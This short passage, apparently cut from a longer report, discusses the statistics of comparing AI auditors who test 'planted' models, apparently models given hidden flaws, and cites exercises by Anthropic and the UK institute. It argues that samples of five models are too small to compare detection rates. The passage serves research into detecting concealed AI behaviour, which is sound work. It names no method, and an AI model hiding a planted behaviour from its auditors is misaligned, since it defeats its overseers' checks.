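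No published exercise appears to have given the same models to an in-house team, an outside tester and a government institute. Such a comparison would need far more models than the five that Anthropic and the UK institute each used. If two equally good evaluators each tested 20 planted models, chance alone could, about one time in ten, produce a gap as large as one missing 25% of them and the other missing 55%.
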